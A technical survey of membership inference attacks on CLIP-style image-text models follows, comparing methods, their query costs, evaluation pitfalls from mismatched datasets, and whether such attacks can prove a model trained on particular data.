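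The image's scores alone, however, are not enough to calculate the length of the gradient above, which also depends on the similarities between captions. An image-text service does not return those similarities. In the invented example, the dog photo's three shares are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. If the three captions' embeddings are at right angles, the gradient has a length of about 2.8. If each pair of captions has a similarity of 0.8, the length is about 1.3, although the photo's scores, and so its image-to-text loss, are the same.

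An attacker who has already collected the 67 million scores for the ellipsoid can calculate those similarities. The attacker then knows the images' embeddings up to one rotation and can place any caption in the same coordinates with 512 more scores. Since a rotation doesn't change the length of the gradient, Loss-Grad could in principle run on scores alone. The attacker would have to know or estimate the temperature, and the scores would need enough digits to keep errors in the recovered embeddings smaller than the slight differences between members and non-members that the attack depends on.

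## Attacks on a single image-caption pair

Most published attacks on CLIP need far fewer queries than recovering embeddings from scores does, and some need only a handful. They differ mainly in what they compare a pair's score with.

### One score and a threshold

In the cosine similarity attack of Ko and colleagues, the attacker submits an image $x$ with its caption $y$, receives the score $s(x,y)$, and answers "member" if

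$$s(x,y) > \kappa$$

for some threshold $\kappa$. This takes one query per pair, and the attacker doesn't need to know how the model works or what kind of data it trained on.

The attacker has to choose a threshold. Researchers who report an AUC can skip this step because the AUC covers all thresholds. An attacker could score some pairs that cannot be in the training set and choose a threshold that few of them exceed. Ko and colleagues found that non-members' scores roughly follow a bell curve. If the scores have a mean of 0.24 and a standard deviation of 0.05, a threshold of 0.356 wrongly flags about 1% of non-members.

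### Adding up the drops from altered copies

Ko and colleagues noticed that when they altered an image, its score with the original caption fell further for members than for non-members. Their augmentation-enhanced attack uses these drops. The attacker makes $K$ altered copies of the image by resizing, cropping, rotating, recolouring, shifting or mirroring it, and scores each copy with the original caption. If $s_0$ is the original score and $s_k$ the score of copy $k$, the attack score is the original score plus all the drops:

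$$s_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{K}(s_0 - s_k) = (K+1)\,s_0 - \sum_{k=1}^{K}s_k$$

The two sides are equal because $s_0$ appears once on its own and once in each of the $K$ drops. The attack takes $K+1$ queries, which is seven for six alterations. The attacker needs no more knowledge than in the first attack.

With three alterations and invented scores, the two attacks can disagree:

| | Original | Cropped | Rotated | Recoloured | Attack score |
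|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 4 × 0.33 − 0.95 = 0.37 |
| Pair B | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 4 × 0.29 − 0.72 = 0.44 |

A threshold of 0.30 on the original score classifies A as a member and B as a non-member. A threshold of 0.40 on the new attack score reverses both classifications, because B's score depends much more on the exact picture than A's does.

The formula also gives some protection against captions that score high with any image. If a caption adds 0.05 to every score in a row, the attack score rises by only 0.05, no matter how many copies the attacker makes. The drops, however, add up with each copy.

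But the size of a drop also depends on the picture. Mirroring a photo of a shop sign makes the sign unreadable, so the photo's score with a caption that quotes the sign will probably fall whether or not the model trained on it, while a mirrored apple still looks like an apple. Cropping has a different problem, because Radford and colleagues trained CLIP on random crops. A cropped copy of a member may closely resemble an image the model saw in training, so its score may not drop much.

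### Learning from pairs posted after the release

For the weakly supervised attack, the attacker needs some pairs that are certainly non-members and a larger collection of unknown status. It works as follows:

1. The attacker collects pairs posted after the model's release. For a model trained on LAION-400M, pairs posted after 2021 qualify. Pictures that their owner never published would also do.
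2. The attacker scores these pairs and computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$.
3. The attacker scores the collection of unknown status and marks every pair with $s(x,y) \ge \mu + \lambda\sigma$ as a likely member.
4. The attacker trains a classifier to separate the likely members from the known non-members, using the image and caption embeddings as input.
5. To test a new pair, the attacker requests its two embeddings and runs the classifier on them.

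A high $\lambda$ gives cleaner labels but fewer of them, and leaves out members with ordinary scores. When Ko and colleagues picked "likely members" at random, 37.5% of them were non-members. The share was 30% with $\lambda = 0.5$, the value they chose, and 22% with $\lambda = 1.5$.

The classifier therefore learns mostly from high-scoring members but has to recognise low-scoring ones too. Ko and colleagues suggest that it can because both kinds share features that indicate membership. When they plotted the embeddings in two dimensions, the two groups covered similar areas. The overlap fits their explanation, but it would also occur if the groups merely came from the same collection.

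*Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) reports that the makers of LAION-5B scored their pairs with one of OpenAI's CLIP models and discarded those whose image and text were not close. The remaining pairs will tend to score high even with a CLIP model that never trained on them. *Probing Local Conditional Fit for Diffusion Model Membership Inference* (2026) reports a mean CLIP similarity of 0.270 for LAION pairs used to train Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and 0.241 for pairs from a later crawl, with a standard deviation of 0.053 for the later pairs. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the cut-off would be about 0.267, so roughly half of the LAION pairs would count as likely members because of how they were selected.

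Embeddings also carry information about subject and caption style, so the classifier can learn to recognise which collection a pair came from instead of whether the model was trained on it. Webster and Furon warn that collecting non-members later than members makes such attacks less trustworthy.

An attacker with score-only access can carry out the first three steps unchanged. For the classifier, the attacker would have to replace each embedding with a list of scores against fixed captions or images, and a full replacement would take 1,024 scores per pair. A shorter list might be enough, made up of the pair's own score, the drops in score for a few altered copies, and the average scores with some other captions and images. Computing it would take perhaps a hundred scores per pair. The shorter list would also give the classifier less information about subject and style, so it would be less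 able to learn those instead of membership.

### EncoderMI and the agreement between copies

*EncoderMI* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2021) also uses altered copies of an image, but leaves out the caption and compares the copies with one another. The attacker makes $n$ copies, requests their embeddings and computes the cosine similarity of each pair of embeddings, which gives $n(n-1)/2$ values, or 45 for ten copies. In the simplest version, the attacker averages these values and answers "member" if the average is high enough. In another, a small neural network receives the values sorted from largest to smallest.

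The attacker needs examples whose membership is known to set the threshold or train the network. Liu and colleagues get them by splitting a collection of 20,000 images in half, training an encoder on one half, and computing the 45 values for images from both halves. To attack CLIP, they reused classifiers built this way from encoders that were trained on small pictures and had a different architecture and training method from CLIP's. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know how CLIP was trained. The attack tests only the image, so a picture that was in the training set with a different caption still counts as a member.

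Liu and colleagues argue that the attack should work on CLIP because training pulls every copy of an image towards the same caption, and so towards the other copies. At CLIP's usual scores, closeness to the same caption only loosely constrains how similar the copies are to each other. Two images that both score 0.3 with a caption can have a similarity as low as $2\times0.3^2-1 = -0.82$. Copies of one picture will be fairly similar anyway because they show the same thing, so the attack depends on training making them noticeably more similar.

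Their test on OpenAI's CLIP cannot settle whether it does. They had no list of the training data, so they used 1,000 images from a web search as probable members and joined pairs of other search results into single pictures that were certain to be non-members. Random crops of a joined picture will often show different halves, which lowers the agreement between copies regardless of what the model was trained on. This effect may account for part of the reported accuracy of 66% to 75%.

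An attacker who sees only similarity scores would first have to recover the geometry of the embeddings, then obtain another 512 scores per copy, or 5,120 for ten.

### Why a well-chosen caption defeats a threshold

A single threshold on the similarity score can misclassify pairs, because the score also depends on how well the caption describes the image. Any good CLIP model will give a high score to a shop's photo of an apple captioned "a red apple on a white background", even if it never trained on that pair. A family photo captioned "Grandma's 80th" may score low even if the model trained on it repeatedly, because the caption describes so little of what is visible.

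Carlini and colleagues demonstrated the same problem for image classifiers. They trained 1,024 models on random halves of a dataset and recorded the loss of individual images in models trained with and without them. Some images had a low loss even in models that had never seen them. Others had a high loss when left out, and training on them reduced it a lot for some and much less for others. The threshold for a suspiciously low loss therefore differs between images, and the same should be true of the threshold for a suspiciously high CLIP score.

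### Comparing with other captions and images

Some pairs score high because the image or the caption fits almost anything. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe this problem in *CLIPLoss and Norm-Based Data Selection Methods for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, where they use CLIP scores to choose training data. A caption containing the word "image" scores well with nearly any picture, and a very plain picture matches words such as "white", "empty" and "circle". Their corrected score is the pair's contrastive loss multiplied by the temperature and averaged over ten random batches, so a low value indicates a good match. An attacker with embeddings can compute it easily, but one with only similarity scores would need 65,535 queries per pair for a single batch of CLIP's original size.

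Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025), in *Captured by Captions*, use plain averages instead:

$$A(x,y)=s(x,y)-\frac1m\sum_{t}s(x,t)-\frac1m\sum_{v}s(v,y)$$

Here $t$ runs over $m$ other captions and $v$ over $m$ other images, none of them from the training set. This calculation needs $2m+1$ scores per pair and doesn't require knowing the temperature. Plain averages are also much steadier than averages of exponentials. If an image's scores with other captions have a standard deviation of 0.03, the average over 100 of them will typically be off by about 0.003.

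Suppose a pair with the caption "product image" scores 0.30, while its picture averages 0.10 with other captions and its caption averages 0.22 with other pictures. Then $A$ is 0.30 − 0.10 − 0.22 = −0.02. A pair with a more specific caption might score 0.27, with averages of 0.10 and 0.08, so its $A$ is 0.27 − 0.10 − 0.08 = 0.09. The second pair ranks higher by $A$, although its raw score is lower.

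The correction barely lowers the apple pair's high score, because the caption fits that photograph and few others. To address this, the attacker could compare the pair with similar ones, following the general idea of *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026). For CLIP, this would mean collecting other well-captioned apple photographs that are certainly non-members and checking whether the tested pair scores higher. Finding enough close matches for an unusual pair would be difficult.

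### Subtracting a reference model's score

A second CLIP model that never trained on the pair gives a more direct estimate of how well its caption fits. Different CLIP models use somewhat different ranges of scores, so the attacker should put them on a common scale first. If $f$ is the model under attack and $g$ the reference model, a suitable attack score is

$$\frac{s_f(x,y)-\mu_f}{\sigma_f}-\frac{s_g(x,y)-\mu_g}{\sigma_g}$$

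with the means and standard deviations taken from known non-members. Suppose $f$ has a mean of 0.24 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and $g$ has 0.26 and 0.04. If both models give the apple 0.34, it is two standard deviations above the mean in each, and the difference is zero. If the family photo gets 0.24 from $f$ and 0.20 from $g$, the difference is 1.5. The attack costs one query, since the attacker can run a public reference model at home.

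It is hard to know whether the reference model also trained on the pair. If it did, the subtraction may remove the signal the attacker is looking for. OpenAI's training set is secret, and the public collections overlap. Ko and colleagues, for example, had to remove pairs that LAION shared with their other datasets.

A poor reference model also causes false alarms. If $g$ was trained on few pictures of boats, $f$ will seem unusually good at matching any boat picture to its caption, including pairs it was not trained on. *Is Difficulty Calibration All We Need?* (2024) describes a related error in attacks on classifiers, where subtracting a reference score raises the membership scores of some non-members that the target model handles badly. It proposes giving the attack both the original and the corrected score.

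*Captured by Captions* removes the doubt about the reference by training it for the purpose. Its measure, CLIPMem, is the difference in $A$ between a model trained on the pair and one trained without it:

$$\text{CLIPMem}(x,y)=A_f(x,y)-A_g(x,y)$$

Training a separate reference model for every image-caption pair would be impractical, so the experiments train $f$ and $g$ on a large shared dataset, plus some pairs used only for $f$ and others used only for $g$. These two models are then enough to test thousands of examples.

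In one experiment, 500 of 5,000 pairs used to train only $f$ had wrong or imprecise captions. Their average CLIPMem was 0.59, against 0.44 for the correctly captioned pairs. Training therefore had the strongest effect on the poorly captioned pairs, which a raw threshold is most likely to label non-members. However, the models trained for 100 passes on MSCOCO, a small dataset by CLIP's standards.

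CLIPMem needs only similarity scores from $f$, but it is more a measurement tool for developers than an attack. An outsider who lacks the training data cannot train $g$, which must be trained on the same data as $f$ except the pair.

*An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024) describes a test by Jayaraman and colleagues that also uses a purpose-built reference model. It measures whether a model has memorised objects that were in a training image but not in its caption. For each caption, the test finds the closest images in a public set and checks whether they contain the objects from the original image. If the model trained on the pair finds more of these objects than the reference model does, it has memorised something beyond the caption. Ranking the public images takes only one score per image, so score-only access to the model under attack would be enough. The test gives only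 indirect evidence of membership, and whoever runs it needs the original image to know which objects to look for.

### Shadow models: LiRA and RMIA

With one reference model, the attacker cannot tell whether a difference in scores is unusual, because even two models trained on the same data differ by chance. The attacker can train shadow models that imitate the target and use them to estimate how much scores differ by chance.

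In the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), Carlini and colleagues train many shadow models on random halves of a dataset, so that about half of the models have seen any given example. They fit one bell curve to the example's results in the models that saw it and another to its results in the rest. Then they query the target and compute

$$\Lambda=\frac{p(\phi\mid\mu_{\text{in}},\sigma_{\text{in}})}{p(\phi\mid\mu_{\text{out}},\sigma_{\text{out}})}$$

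where $\phi$ is the target's result. A ratio above one favours membership.

Suppose a pair's CLIP scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 0.31 in models trained on it, a mean of 0.29 in models not trained on it, and a standard deviation of 0.01 in both groups. If the target returns 0.315, the likelihood ratio for membership is $e^{3}$, or about 20. Suppose another pair has means of 0.36 and 0.35, with the same standard deviation, and the target returns 0.345. Its ratio is only 0.37, even though its score is higher.

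For classifiers, $\phi$ is not the probability $p$ of the correct class but $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, because this follows a bell curve more closely. If we take $p$ to be the true caption's softmax share in CLIP, the same quantity becomes

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{s_{ii}}{\tau}-\log\sum_{j\ne i}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}$$

which is the pair's own score, divided by the temperature $\tau$, minus a term for the image's scores $s_{ij}$ with the other captions. LiRA on CLIP would therefore include a correction for other captions as well as one for the difficulty of the pair. An attacker who wants to spend only one query on the target can use the plain similarity score in both the shadow models and the target.

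The attack also has an offline version for attackers who cannot train new models for each pair they test. It uses only models that were not trained on the pair, and estimates how often such models would produce a result at least as high as the target's. For the first pair above, the estimate is 0.6%.

Carlini and colleagues used 64 shadow models for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and 256 for smaller datasets. Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, designed an alternative called RMIA that can work with a single reference model. It compares the tested example $x$ with many random examples $z$ from the same population:

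$$\text{LR}(x,z)=\frac{p_f(x)/\bar p(x)}{p_f(z)/\bar p(z)}$$

Here $p_f$ is the probability the target gives to the correct answer, and $\bar p$ is the average of that probability over the reference models. The attack score is the share of examples $z$ for which this ratio is at least $\gamma$, a constant of one or more. If the attacker has only reference models that were not trained on $x$, the method raises $\bar p(x)$ to compensate.

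For CLIP, $p$ could be the true caption's share in a fixed list of captions. Suppose the target gives the tested pair 0.60 and the reference model gives it 0.40, a ratio of 1.5. Four random pairs have ratios of 0.91, 1.02, 1.20 and 1.67. With $\gamma = 1$, the tested pair's attack score is 0.75 because its ratio is higher than three of these four. The random pairs show how much the two models differ in general, which a simple subtraction doesn't account for. The attacker can reuse the random pairs' scores for every later test.

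### What shadow models would cost for CLIP

Gomez trained a medium-sized CLIP model, ViT-B/16, on 400 million pairs in about 70 hours with 128 NVIDIA H100 processors, or about 8,960 processor-hours. Training 64 shadow models would take about 573,000 processor-hours, or six months on the same processors, and training 256 would take two years.

*Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) reports that training 64 small image classifiers for LiRA took 5.8 processor-hours. For a language model with about a billion parameters and a modest training set, it estimates that training 127 reference models would take 932 processor-hours. That is roughly a tenth of what Gomez used for one CLIP model.

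Besides the expense, shadow models are hard to build because they should be trained like the target on similar data, and Ko and colleagues point out that developers often don't disclose these details. Smaller models trained on less data would be affordable, but they would probably memorise each pair more strongly than the target did and so lead the attacker to misjudge the scores that the target gives to members.

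RMIA with one or two public CLIP models is therefore the most realistic of these methods for an outsider. According to *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026), LiRA does little better than guessing with only two shadow models. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) finds LiRA stronger when many reference models are available, but suggests RMIA for people who can train only about 16.

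No published experiment seems to have tried either method on single pairs against a CLIP model trained on hundreds of millions of pairs. In the closest recent work, Cheng and colleagues compared shadow-model attacks on CLIP with their own identity inference method and reported that the shadow-model attacks missed many members. Their test was about people and names, so it is weak evidence about individual pairs.

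The argument that shadow models take too much compute to train also doesn't apply to every CLIP-style model. If a hospital fine-tunes a public CLIP model on 10,000 scans, an attacker with similar scans can start from the same public model and repeat only the short fine-tuning stage for each shadow model. The public model is also a natural reference, because it was almost certainly not trained on the hospital's scans.

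## Testing attacks on matched data

An attack that sorts image-caption pairs into members and non-members may be detecting that the model was trained on a pair, or only that the pair comes from the same dataset as the training data. Early tests on CLIP took members from one dataset and non-members from others, so an attack could do well without detecting any memorisation. When Gomez took both groups from a single source, the published attacks did barely better than guessing.

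### Members from one dataset, non-members from others

Ko and colleagues attacked OpenCLIP models (open reproductions of CLIP) trained on LAION-400M. The members were LAION pairs, and the non-members came from CC3M, CC12M and MSCOCO. They removed pairs that appeared in both sets and tested three sizes of image encoder, the largest being ViT-L/14.

| Attack | AUC, ViT-B/32 | AUC, ViT-B/16 | AUC, ViT-L/14 | TPR at 1% FPR, ViT-L/14 |
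|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.746 | 0.759 | 0.788 | 4.9% |
| Augmentation-enhanced | 0.763 | 0.790 | 0.795 | 8.4% |
| Weakly supervised | 0.920 | 0.935 | 0.941 | 76.1% |

They concluded that even a model that generalises well from a very large dataset can compromise privacy.

Researchers normally split one dataset into members and non-members. Ko and colleagues gave two reasons for not doing so in their main experiments. First, all four datasets come from the internet, so the researchers thought it realistic for a developer to train on one while an attacker scrapes another. Second, they wanted to attack the public OpenCLIP models, which were trained on all of LAION-400M, leaving none of it to use as non-members. Models trained on smaller parts of LAION, such as 240 million pairs, performed much worse and were less interesting targets.

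The lack of unused LAION pairs was a real obstacle, and Gomez got around it only by training a new model. The argument from realism is weaker. A photographer who wants to know whether a model was trained on a certain picture has a web image with alt text. This looks like a LAION pair, so an attack that detects LAION's style would classify it as a member whether or not LAION contains it.

One of Ko and colleagues' own results also fits poorly with memorisation. The same attacks worked less well on models trained on CC12M, which has about a thirtieth as many pairs as LAION-400M, even though models usually memorise more of a smaller training set. For ViT-B/32, the cosine similarity attack's AUC fell from 0.746 with LAION-400M to 0.696 with CC12M, and the weakly supervised attack's fell from 0.920 to 0.793. Ko and colleagues suggest that the CC12M models may have overfitted more, but overfitting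 normally makes membership inference easier.

Differences between the datasets offer a simpler explanation. LAION includes only pairs with high CLIP scores, so its pairs tend to score high with any CLIP model. This helps the attack when LAION pairs are the members, but it hurt the attack in the CC12M test, where they were among the non-members.

### A classifier that never queries the model

Das, Zhang and Tramèr proposed a simple check for this problem in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024). They train a classifier to separate members from non-members without access to the model. If this blind baseline succeeds, the two groups differ in ways unrelated to training, so an attack's success on the same groups is not evidence of memorisation.

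Gomez applied the check to Ko and colleagues' choice of datasets. The classifier counts the words in each caption, ignoring their order, and learns from labelled examples which words are more common among members. For example, a caption that contains a person's name is unlikely to come from CC3M. Gomez trained the classifier on 80% of the pairs and tested it on the rest. It reached an AUC of 0.984 and found 96.0% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. Ko and colleagues' best attack, which does query the model, found 76.1%.

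Monte Carlo dropout, which requires the model's weights, did even better on ViT-L/14, with an AUC of 0.995. Gomez included it because researchers commonly use it to detect data unlike what a model was trained on. Its success suggests that an attack can do well on this test by spotting unfamiliar data.

The blind baseline trains on labelled members, which an outsider would not have, so it is not a realistic attack. Its success shows only that the other attacks could have relied on differences between the datasets. The weakly supervised attack could use these differences most easily because it trains on whole embeddings, but LAION's filtering also affects the single number that the cosine similarity attack uses.

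Gomez's figures for Ko and colleagues' three attacks match the originals to the last digit. They were probably copied rather than measured again, so they should not count as an independent replication.

### One source for both groups

To test attacks fairly, Gomez built CLIP-MIA-Bench, a public benchmark with its own models, data and code. Its image-text pairs come from the large version of CommonPool, where about 80% of the images were still available. Gomez shrank large images to at most 512 pixels on the longer side and blurred detected faces. Filtering by CLIP score left about 400 million pairs.

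The download software stores pairs in files called shards, with 10,000 pairs in each. CommonPool's list is in random order, so each shard is a random sample of the whole. Gomez set aside 26 shards before training as non-members and afterwards picked 26 of the training shards as members. Each side provides 27,000 pairs for testing and about 200,000 more for attacks that need examples to learn from. (Gomez counts 43,026 shards in total and 40,000 for training, and does not account for the other 3,000.)

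The published CLIP-MIA-Bench records are untidy. The members include a 64-pixel album cover, a Japanese shop's long description of a denim rack, and a stock photograph of dried apricots in which the software mistakenly detected a face. Such flaws don't help an attacker here because they are equally likely among members and non-members.

Gomez trained a ViT-B/16 model for 32 passes over the 400 million pairs. Its average accuracy on 38 standard tasks was 56.3%, the same as OpenAI's CLIP of that size and 0.1 points above the OpenCLIP model trained on LAION-400M. This result resolves Ko and colleagues' concern that a model trained for such tests would be too weak to be worth attacking.

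This table compares the two tests for ViT-B/16:

| Attack | AUC, different datasets | AUC, matched data | TPR at 1% FPR, matched data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind baseline | 0.984 | 0.501 | 0.98% |
| Cosine similarity | 0.759 | 0.511 | 1.07% |
| Augmentation-enhanced | 0.790 | 0.513 | 1.00% |
| Weakly supervised | 0.935 | 0.501 | 0.88% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.983 | 0.526 | 0.60% |
| Loss-Grad | 0.888 | 0.535 | 1.75% |

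The blind baseline scored 0.501, confirming that the captions no longer separate the two groups. The weakly supervised attack, which had been by far the best of Ko and colleagues' three, fell to the same level. Gomez's Loss-Grad did best, but a customer with score-only access could not easily use it.

The similarity score probably contains a little information about membership at this scale, although Gomez writes that only Loss-Grad, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.528 to 0.540, is statistically better than guessing. With 27,000 member pairs and 27,000 non-member pairs, an attack with no information would get an AUC within 0.005 of 0.5 in 95% of tests. If Gomez ran the other attacks on all these pairs, the cosine similarity attack's 0.511 is too high to be chance, and so are the results for altered copies and dropout. Dropout's 0.526 would be distinguishable from guessing even with a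 fifth of the pairs.

That trace has almost no practical use for judging a single pair. In the earlier example of a photographer with 1,000 members among 100,000 pictures, a 1% false-positive rate would produce about 990 false alarms. The cosine similarity attack would correctly flag about 11 members, Loss-Grad 17 or 18, and random guessing 10. Even with Loss-Grad, fewer than one in fifty flagged pictures would be a member. Dropout would find only six members, fewer than guessing, because its small advantage does not come from the highest-scoring pairs.

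### The same mistake with generative models

Tests on language models have had the same problem. WikiMIA, a common test, uses Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from 2023 or later as non-members. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Das and colleagues' word-counting classifier found 94.7% of the members at a 5% false-positive rate, far more than the best attack.

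Images can differ between datasets in ways that people don't notice. *Revisiting Data Auditing in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined a test in which the members were real pictures and the non-members were pictures DALL-E had generated from the same captions. The subjects were nearly the same, but a simple classifier separated the groups with an AUC of 0.996 using ten numbers that describe how much fine and coarse detail an image has. A blind baseline that reads only captions, like Gomez's, would miss such a difference. The random choice of shards in CLIP-MIA-Bench should prevent such differences between members and non-members.

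Zhu and colleagues also tested whether attacks detect which dataset an image came from instead of whether it was a member. They built a set of only members, half from MSCOCO and half from LAION, and measured how well the attacks could tell the halves apart. An attack that detects only membership should get an AUC of about 0.5, but one attack on the model LLaVA-OneVision got 0.909. On a set of only non-members, half recent photographs and half generated pictures, the same type of attack got 0.905. These numbers do not apply to CLIP, but they show how an attack can appear to succeed when there is no difference in membership to detect.

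When members and non-members came from MSCOCO's own random split, no attack in their comparison got above 0.60. Miyamoto, Fan and colleagues (2025) report similar results in *OpenLVLM-MIA* for a LLaVA-like model they trained entirely on public data. Its image encoder was an OpenCLIP model trained on LAION-2B, which also supplied some of the members. Across ten attacks and three stages of training, AUCs ranged from 0.407 to 0.527.

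The AUC of 0.407 is suspicious because, with 1,000 images on each side, chance would rarely push an AUC below 0.47. An attacker who reversed every answer would get 0.593. For two of the three stages, Miyamoto and colleagues took non-members from a different web collection, COYO-700M, and a classifier that saw only the images could still partly separate members from non-members. The classifier's AUC was highest, at 0.583, for the same stage that produced the 0.407. A remaining difference between the collections is therefore a likely cause of the low AUC.

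*CheckMIABench* uses the order of training to separate members from non-members, so it doesn't need a second collection. Wang and colleagues take a copy of a language model saved partway through its first pass over shuffled data. The texts it has already been trained on are members, and those still to come are non-members. Six published attacks on Pythia models of five sizes got AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513, no better than their blind baselines. Researchers could test CLIP models the same way if a developer published the training order and a copy from the first pass. A copy from a later pass wouldn't work, because the model would already have been trained on every pair.

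Wang and colleagues also warn against removing non-members that overlap with the training data, because this can make matched groups different again. Suppose a popular picture has a thousand copies in a web collection. A random split puts some of them in the training set, so the clean-up removes all the others from the non-members. Popular pictures then occur only among members, and an attacker can identify many members just by recognising popular pictures. Leaving the copies in also causes a problem, because some supposed non-members are then copies of pictures the model was trained on.

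### How far the CLIP result reaches

Gomez changed the model and its training data as well as the test, so the fall from 0.935 to 0.501 was not measured in a controlled experiment. Still, the two ViT-B/16 models had training sets of about the same size and performed almost equally well. A difference in how much they memorised is unlikely to explain such a large fall, particularly since the blind baseline's score fell along with the attacks' scores.

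The matched result at 400 million pairs is for only one architecture, ViT-B/16, and a larger encoder might memorise more. Ko and colleagues' AUCs rose with encoder size, but this could also be because larger encoders were more sensitive to differences between the datasets in their test. Training-set size also matters, as Gomez's models were easier to attack when trained on fewer pairs.

The test pairs are also a random sample, so the results are weak evidence about rare cases. If the attack always caught one member in a thousand, its true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate would rise only from 1.0% to 1.1%. The cosine similarity attack's 1.07% is compatible with such a group, which would number 400,000 in a training set of 400 million pairs. Results at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which Carlini and colleagues recommend, would be better at revealing the group, but Gomez does not give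 them.

Pairs that occur many times in the training data are the most obvious candidates. Zhu and colleagues found that LLaVA-OneVision's internal values separated members from non-members unusually well for MSCOCO images. They then noticed that many of these images occurred several times in the training data, which included datasets that reuse them, and they suspect that the repetition strengthened the signal. Gomez did not test repeated or unusual pairs separately, and does not mention removing copies between the shards. A repeated picture may therefore have been in both groups, which would hide some of what the model had memorised.

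None of the attacks in Gomez's comparison used shadow models or a reference model. Wang and colleagues point out that attacks with many reference models have succeeded against language models, even on pretraining data, although they lacked the resources to run such attacks on their own benchmark. These attacks might also work against CLIP.

Further training on a small collection is a different case. Zhu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 for ten passes on two sets of document and chart images, and simple attacks then reached AUCs of 0.61 to 0.65 on matched data. With the original training text available, the attacks reached 0.75 to 0.79 after only three passes. An attacker who has the original caption for a CLIP-style model is in a similar position, so the result at 400 million pairs should not reassure a hospital that fine-tunes CLIP on its own scans.

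### Whether a successful attack would be proof

Even a much better attack might not convince a court. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that no such attack, present or future, can on its own prove that a large commercial model was trained on ordinary data, because the accuser cannot show that a false accusation is unlikely. For a given pair $x$, the accuser would have to show that this probability is small:

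$$\text{FPR}=\Pr_{f\sim\text{Train}(D\setminus\{x\})}\big[\,T(f,x)\in S\,\big]$$

Here $D\setminus\{x\}$ is the developer's training data without the pair $x$, $f$ is a model trained on that data, $T$ is the attack score, and $S$ is the range of scores that leads to an accusation. The pair is fixed, and the probability is over the randomness of training.

Measuring the false accusation rate would require training many models on the developer's data without the image-text pair in question. An outsider does not have that data, and the training would take too much computing anyway. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% would require testing about 300 such models without a single false accusation. Training them on the processors Gomez used would take 2.4 years.

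Researchers usually run the attack on other examples that cannot have been in the training data, and count the false alarms. Zhang and colleagues object that this varies the example while keeping the model fixed, so it doesn't measure how often the attack would be wrong about a particular example $x$ across models trained without it. Suppose that a model trained without $x$ has a loss of 0 on it half the time and 1 otherwise, depending on chance in training, while its loss on every other unseen example is always 1. An attack that labels an example as training data whenever the loss is below 0.5 would be wrong about $x$ half the time, but would produce no false alarms on the other examples.

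The comparison examples must also resemble the disputed one. Using material published after the model's release has the same problem as Ko and colleagues' test. An accuser could instead compare examples from just before and just after data collection ended, but this limits the test to works from a short period, and the developer may have collected a particular website's data years earlier.

Another proposal is to compare a published work with drafts that the author never published, but publication itself interferes with this comparison. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling had picked Harry Potter's name at random from a list that also contained "Leo Osborne". A language model that was not trained on the books would still assign a higher probability to the version with "Harry Potter", because it learned the name from reviews and encyclopedia articles. CLIP would have the same problem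 with a well-known painting, because it could match a museum's own photograph to the painting's title after training only on other people's photographs.

Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that attacks often flag unseen examples that closely resemble a real member. They described how a company accused of using someone's data could show the court these false alarms to discredit the accusation. For a CLIP-style model, the lookalikes might be other shots from the same photo session. Someone who objects to any use of their likeness may not care which shot the developer used, but a claim about one particular photograph depends on whether that exact shot was used.

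One reply is that the argument applies mainly to outsiders. If the developer sets aside random pairs before training, as Gomez did, an auditor can measure how often an attack falsely flags a randomly chosen pair. Zhang and colleagues accept membership inference where the evaluator controls the data, for example to test a privacy defence. But an auditor with that much access could look up whether the disputed pair is in the training data. The attack is then useful for measuring how much a model leaks, but adds nothing as proof of what the model was trained on.

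Another possible reply to Zhang and colleagues is to test many pictures at once. Zhu and colleagues, who were not writing in answer to them, averaged attack scores over sets of up to 100 images and got much better results than for single images. In a rough calculation for CLIP, if similarity scores follow bell curves of equal width and the pairs are independent, an AUC of 0.511 for one pair becomes about 0.61 for averages over 100 pairs, 0.81 for 1,000 and more than 0.99 for 10,000, which a picture agency might have. But averaging also amplifies every other difference between the agency's pictures and the comparison pictures, including differences in style or caption quality, so it doesn't make the attack's false-positive rate any easier to establish.

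An accuser who prepares before publishing can establish it. Zhang and colleagues recommend adding a canary, a random piece of text chosen from a large set of equally likely alternatives. Later, the owner ranks all the alternatives by how familiar they seem to the model. If the model was not trained on the canary, and the canary has not influenced anything else in the training data, the chance that it ranks among the top $k$ is at most

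$$\frac{k}{|\mathcal X|}$$

where $|\mathcal X|$ is the number of alternatives. Nobody has to train another model or find matching non-members.

This method would suit a CLIP service that returns only scores. A photographer could add one of 1,000 random codes to a picture's alt text and later score the picture with all 1,000 versions of the caption. Treating a top-ten score for the published version as evidence of training would give a false-positive rate of at most 1%. The photographer could also combine results from several pictures. Suppose they publish 400 pictures and toss a coin for each to decide which of two codes to add. If the model was trained on none of them, the published code should score higher for about 200 pictures, and the probability of 230 or more is about one in 600.

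Odd strings do survive in web-scale training sets. For example, one member of CLIP-MIA-Bench has the caption "document-template-MS-Word-example-7a". It is less certain that a model trained on hundreds of millions of pairs would learn a code that appeared with only one picture. If it did not, the test would produce few false accusations against developers but miss most cases where the data was used. Zhang and colleagues' two other methods, watermarking text and extracting it word for word, require a model that writes text, so they don't work on a service that returns only a similarity score.

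## Why the score gap shrinks as the training set grows

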